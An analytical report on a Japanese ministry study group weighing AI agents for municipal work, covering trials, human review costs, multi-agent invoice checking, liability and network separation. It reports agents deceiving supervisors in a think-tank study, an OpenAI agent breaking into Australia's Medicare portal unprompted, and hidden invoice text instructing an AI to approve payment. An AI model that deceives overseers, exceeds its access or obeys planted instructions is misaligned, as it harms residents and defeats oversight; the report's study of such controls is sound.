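The group first met on 9 July under Osamu Sudo, a professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. Its ten members include legal scholars, a lawyer, and officials from Hamamatsu, Kobe, Ichinomiya and Tobetsu, a small town in Hokkaido. The ministry wants the group to study how AI could reorganise local governments' work as well as speed it up (*地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）*, 2026). The group is looking at shared platforms, how an AI function tested on one task could be used for others, and which laws are written on the assumption that a person does the work.

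On 7 September the group's members heard from national officials, municipalities and companies about their use of generative AI and how agents work. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, on 4 November the ministry sorted the opinions so far under four headings, including agents. It planned a fourth meeting for about December, partly on the progress of its trials, a fifth in February 2027 on agents and specialist support, and a sixth in about March for interim findings. Jiji Press reports that the final report is expected around summer 2027. The group meets in private and the ministry's summaries do not name speakers, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an opinion came from a professor or someone who runs a city's systems.

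### Fixed steps or a plan of its own

The ministry distinguishes two types of agent. A workflow agent follows steps that the municipality has laid down in advance. The ministry's example is an official's request for a business trip:

1. The official tells the system to arrange a trip to a certain prefecture on a certain day.
2. One agent copies an earlier request for the same trip if there is one, checks the official's calendar and works out the fares and hotel costs.
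3. The official looks over the plan briefly and approves it.
4. A second agent compares the plan with the travel rules and passes it on if it finds no breach.
5. A third agent checks that the budget can cover the trip, and if so the system approves the request.

Apparently, the only person in this chain is the one who wants to travel. That may be acceptable for a train ticket, because the rules are clear and the sums are small. The municipality can also test each step separately, for example by giving the second agent fifty trips that break a rule and counting how many it stops. Once a step works, other procedures can reuse it.

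An autonomous agent chooses its own steps. In the ministry's example, a resident who is moving enters the new address and asks the municipality's agent to handle everything connected with the move. The agent works out which procedures apply and in what order, operates several computer systems and reports when it has finished. The ministry thinks that this type suits work that crosses departments, but that officials would need to approve and monitor what it does.

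Such an agent is much harder to test, because a single person who rents a flat needs different procedures from a family with a baby and a disabled grandparent. Ten procedures that may or may not apply give 1,024 combinations, before counting the order in which the agent could carry them out. Checking afterwards is laborious too. In a hypothetical case, if an agent takes 30 actions for each of 20,000 moves a year and an official needs ten seconds to read each logged action, reading the whole log would take about 1,670 hours. The official would still not know whether the agent had left out a procedure it should have started.

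Conventional systems limit which records a user can open, but the ministry doubts that this is enough for autonomous agents. An agent might collect far more information than the task needs because nobody defined what was unnecessary. It might use a valid permission to change or delete a record that officials never meant it to touch, or send data to an outside service. It could also complete several more steps before an official had decided whether to approve the first. But tight restrictions would take away much of the benefit, so the group is also discussing how much freedom to allow.

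The ministry cited a March 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as evidence that the danger is real. The think tank searched more than 180,000 records of agent use that people had posted on the social network X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, such as agents deceiving the people supervising them or disguising their goals. The number grew almost fivefold in about six months. The incidents establish that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but the figures don't measure how often a town's own agent would misbehave, because people are more likely to post an alarming incident than a routine success, and more people were using agents.

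### The trials in Hamamatsu, Kobe and Osaka

The ministry is running two trials in fiscal 2026, one on resident registration in Hamamatsu, a city in Shizuoka prefecture, and one on public assistance in Kobe's Nagata ward. PwC Consulting is helping both cities. As of July, no AI supplier had been chosen. In both trials, observers first accompany officials at work and record each step of a procedure. The team then looks for steps that AI could take over or support, tries out samples or existing products, and draws up a new procedure. In fiscal 2027 the ministry wants to extend the trials and have several local governments put the results into practice.

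When somebody moves to Hamamatsu, an official receives the notification, checks its contents and the person's identity, accepts it, enters it in the resident register and informs the previous municipality. The ministry suggested that AI could look for missing entries and documents, compare the person's face with the photograph on file, and show the official how similar past cases turned out. Its chart also lists an automatic judgement by AI. The entries for public assistance, long-term care insurance and child allowance include a note that an official checks the AI's first screening. The entry for resident registration has no such note, so it is unclear if an official would still decide whether to accept an ordinary move.

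Hamamatsu doubted some of these suggestions, according to the minutes of the July meeting. Residents there no longer fill in the form themselves, so missing entries are not a problem. The city would rather use AI to help staff understand what a visitor wants and record it correctly. It also warned that identity checks differ between municipalities, so a solution that works at its counters may not work elsewhere. People who handle the forms every day could see these points at once, which is a good argument for starting with observation.

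Public assistance involves much more judgement. The table shows the steps of an application, based on the ministry's outline of the procedure and its suggestions for using AI.

| Step | Possible use of AI or automation | Official's part |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Transfer the details into the computer system | Accept the application |
| Other benefits | Search for schemes that might help the person | Decide which ones apply |
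| Money and relatives | Query banks online and link existing data | Investigate savings, income and possible family support |
| First home visit | Transcribe the conversation and draft the record | Visit the applicant and ask the questions |
| Decision | Screen whether the person qualifies | Check the screening and decide |
| Notice | Draft the letter | Answer for its contents |

The official keeps both the home visit and the decision. As in South Korea, a visit gives the official information that the computer lacks. An official who read only an AI summary of somebody else's visit would still make the final decision but would have little basis for disagreeing. Transcription alone can save useful time. In Chiba, a system that the prefecture and eight cities bought together helped cut the time needed to record a welfare consultation by 22.1% on average.

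Osaka tested a workflow agent on its own employees' commuting forms. The city found that the agent could cut the time needed to submit and examine a form by up to about 40%, and planned to try it this fiscal year on applications it receives online. That figure does not show how many mistakes the agent made or how many of them officials caught. The ministry's account does not specify who gives the form final approval. Commuting forms are a sensible place to start, because an employee who gets the wrong allowance will probably notice and can easily complain to a colleague.

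### The argument over checking every case

One participant told the July meeting that agents would not save enough work if officials had to check every case, and that the group would have to balance human involvement against saving labour. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the same opinion was among those the ministry presented in November.

Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to process a form by hand and 12 minutes to check an agent's work properly, a 40% saving that matches Osaka's best result. For 10,000 forms a year, full review would take 2,000 hours, instead of 3,333 by hand. Checking a random tenth would take only 200 hours. But if 2% of the forms contained an error and reviewers noticed half the errors in the forms they checked, full review would catch 100 errors, while checking a tenth would catch only ten. Full review would therefore take 1,800 more hours to catch 90 more errors,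 or 20 hours for each.

The participant's argument is strong for internal paperwork but much weaker for decisions about residents' rights, even where the saving in hours is the same. Few people would have an official spend 20 hours correcting a bus fare, but many would accept those hours to prevent a wrongful refusal of public assistance, which can leave somebody unable to pay the rent.

Another participant went further, suggesting that people alone might become unable to supervise AI as it grows more capable, and that it would then be worth considering AI systems that audit one another, in addition to human control. A municipality could, at least in principle, solve a staff shortage by hiring, but more officials would not help if none of them could follow what the agent was doing.

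Others stressed legal obligations. One participant pointed out that governments have legal duties when they make a decision that disadvantages someone, so they need to be careful with AI whose results are hard to explain. Even the participant who objected to checking every case wanted agents' decisions to be reproducible and explainable.

An earlier ministry group took a cautious position on this in fiscal 2023. Because an authority must give reasons for a formal decision, the group thought officials would have to stay involved as long as AI could not give adequate ones. It also thought people might need to correct the AI when a case called for different considerations from past decisions. The first condition could soon stop protecting anyone if "adequate" only means well written, because language models can already write fluent reasons for a wrong decision as easily as for a right one.

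An office can test whether the reason an agent gives for a recommendation is the real one. If an agent recommends refusing assistance because the applicant's savings are too high, an official can lower the savings in a copy of the file and run the agent again. If it still recommends refusal, either the first answer omitted another reason or the savings were not the real reason. This takes a few minutes, so an office could do it for a sample of cases and for every appeal.

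The test works only if the agent's decisions are reproducible. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question, and vendors change their models. An office that wants to reconstruct a refusal six months later needs the documents the agent read, its instructions, the model version and a record of each action. Tokyo's guidelines of March 2026 call for outputs to be traceable as far as is technically possible and reasonable. In November the study group considered a proposal that logs record on whose behalf an agent was acting and for what purpose.

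PwC Consulting described a compromise that some foreign companies use. They set conditions in advance, such as a maximum sum of money or a minimum level of AI confidence, and send a case to a person when it doesn't meet them. Care-need certification already sorts renewals similarly, by fixed conditions. A sum of money is a reliable condition because the office can read it from the invoice. The AI's confidence is riskier because an agent that misinterprets a rule may report high confidence while getting every case under that rule wrong.

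### Three agents and one invoice

Kyoto prefecture is testing an early form of AI checking AI. Its digital department tried out agents in fiscal 2025 and has since given test accounts to other departments. One of the tools decides whether the prefecture should accept an invoice. An official submits the invoice, the contract and a delivery note or completion report. Three agents then review these papers separately, one from the viewpoint of the department that ordered the work, one as the treasury and one as the auditors' office. A fourth agent sets out their conclusions side by side.

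If the three AI agents agree, Kyoto assumes they are unlikely to have made something up and reduces human checking. If they disagree, officials concentrate on the points where the answers differ. The value of this method depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prefecture receives 10,000 invoices a year and that 200 are faulty. Each agent wrongly accepts 10% of the faulty invoices and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Officials open every invoice except those that all three agents accept. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all three accept a faulty invoice is

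0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. With 200 faulty invoices a year, one would get through about every five years. But if all three agents always make the same mistakes, the chance remains one in ten, and 20 get through every year. The table adds a case in between, where half of each agent's errors occur on invoices that all three get wrong.

| Agents' errors | Invoices officials open | Faulty invoices all three accept |
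|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,856 | 0.2 |
| Half shared | 2,074 | 10 |
| All shared | 1,160 | 20 |

When the agents share more errors, they disagree less often and leave less work for officials. A prefecture that judged the tool by hours saved would therefore rate it more highly as shared errors increased, even though the tool was working less well.

The different roles may help a little, since an agent acting as the treasury will check the payment terms more closely. But if all three run on the same model, they are likely to misread the same smudged figure or misunderstand the same clause. Three different models would still read the same papers, so if somebody forgot to attach an amendment to the contract, all three would compare the invoice with the wrong price. A dishonest supplier could also hide text in the invoice that instructs any AI reading it to approve the payment.

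Research on software gives good reason to doubt that the agents' errors would be independent. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially alike, even when the models came from different companies. Buying the three agents from three vendors would probably help, but by less than the multiplication above suggests.

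Kyoto could measure the problem by adding 100 invoices it knows are faulty. At the error rates above, there would probably be no faulty invoice that all three agents accepted if their errors were independent, but there would be about five if half their errors were shared. This test only covers faults that somebody has thought of, so the prefecture should also check some accepted invoices at random, as German tax offices must do with tax returns.

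### AI that points people to errors

An office can use an unreliable AI auditor's warnings long before it can safely let the auditor close cases. When the auditor flags an invoice for exceeding the contract price, an official can check this by comparing two numbers. But when it finds nothing wrong, the official cannot verify that without doing the whole review.

In the hypothetical office from the first section, an AI system made 400 errors in 20,000 decisions, and unaided reviewers spent ten hours for each error they found. Suppose a second AI flags 500 of those decisions, and 150 of them are wrong. At six minutes each, officials can check all 500 in 50 hours. If they recognise half of the 150 errors, they correct 75, or one for every 40 minutes of checking. The 250 errors that the second AI did not flag remain, but officials find errors 15 times as fast as they did unaided.

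*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues more broadly that American expert agencies have become too complicated for courts, Congress and the public to understand their decisions easily. Procedural rules meant to solve this have made agencies slower and even harder to follow. Caputo argues that AI could translate technical material and identify the assumptions behind a decision, so that overseers could question its substance instead of only confirming that the paperwork exists. The comparison with Japan is interesting because American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI while the government was cutting their staff.

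Caputo would have agencies keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A major change to a model would require a new procedure if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would give more weight to decisions from systems the agency had audited to a set standard. One evaluation can serve many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

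This is persuasive for large governments, although Caputo acknowledges that it would need testing in each field. A village gains less from a better reading of the file if nobody there has time to act on the findings.

Interviews in Germany suggest that central experts could not do all of this work. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials' organisations usually had separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which examined a project when it started or changed. They generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. Some project teams had scaled back their plans before showing them to these units, to avoid a long dispute.

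This arrangement does not suit agents, which act too often for a department to consult a separate unit about every action. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who use the agent would have to do most of the supervision, with some central coordination. Yet the officials they interviewed described colleagues outside the digital units as overworked and short of digital skills, and said they regarded supervising imperfect software as one more burden. The six interviewees were recruited through a course on AI and cannot represent the German civil service, and their answers concern existing digital projects more than experience with agents. But if specialists cannot keep up and ordinary staff have no time, a municipality has to choose agents that need less supervision or let staff use some of the hours the agents save to check them.

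### Who answers for what an agent does

The ministry has asked the study group how an agent's actions relate to the legal powers of the authority using it, and who is responsible for those actions. These questions are harder to answer for an agent than for a drafting tool, because an official who signs an AI-written letter has adopted its contents, while an agent may change a resident's record without any official seeing it happen.

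Participants wanted national guidance because they thought a municipality could not decide alone how much authority to give an agent or who should explain its work. Another part of the ministry is already preparing guidelines on the limits that general administrative law sets for AI. In January 2025, members of its advisory group asked to look at agencies' contracts with AI vendors and to hear from the vendors. In April 2025, a ministry working group noted that national guidance for businesses now covered in more detail how to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users, and that municipalities needed to consider the same question in their contracts.

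The simplest rule for residents would be to hold municipalities responsible for their vendors' software, as the privacy regulator did with the certificate errors. The contract could then let the municipality recover the cost from the vendor. Someone in the office must also have the power to stop the agent and undo its actions. An official who is named as responsible but not given time, logs and a stop button would be blamed for errors without having the means to prevent them.

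Agents may also make contracts. If a town's agent ordered 1,000 chairs instead of 100, it might be unclear whether the town had to pay for them all. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026), experts on a national council raised this problem on 22 October and called on the government to clarify who such contracts belong to. The council's interim summary is due by the end of 2026.

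Privacy law complicates the change-of-address example. Public bodies may use personal information only for the purpose for which they hold it, unless a law or an exception allows more. An agent that handles a whole move needs information from several departments, each of which collected it for its own procedure. One participant suggested keeping this rule but defining purposes by events in a resident's life, such as moving house. This would make the service more convenient but would also let a single faulty agent reach more of a family's records.

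### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, though the agent belonged to the American company OpenAI, not to the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
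| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
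| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |

Nobody had told the agent to attack anything. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. This resembles the ministry's fear that an agent will interpret its task too broadly. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a product sold to a municipality should be less likely to do the same.

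*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's slow disclosure and that three other government systems may also have been affected.

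OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to report it. It must have had logs to find the breach, but nobody stopped the agent while it was acting. Logs help people investigate and repair damage, but preventing it requires limits that apply while the agent is running. The government's delay was much shorter, though Information Age found that the news still took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, whereas in a Japanese town the same email might go unread until the only digital official returned from holiday.

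Most Japanese municipalities already have one strong protection that works without anyone having to read a log. After a large leak from the national pension service in 2015, the internal affairs ministry told municipalities to divide their networks into three parts. The part that handles resident records, tax and social security cannot normally communicate with the others, and in most municipalities the computers that staff use for everyday work are also cut off from the internet. An outside agent that broke into a town's website would have great difficulty reaching its tax records, and an agent working inside the protected network could not easily send those records out.

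Network separation also hinders the agents the study group is considering. Participants complained that municipalities had been adding AI to a network design that was never meant for it, and many municipal systems have no interface through which an agent could work. Some want a design that checks each user and device at every connection instead of keeping whole networks apart. This could let an agent handle a family's move across several departments, but somebody would have to update permissions whenever staff changed jobs or a vendor added a function. A small town should keep its networks separate until another organisation can reliably do that work for it.
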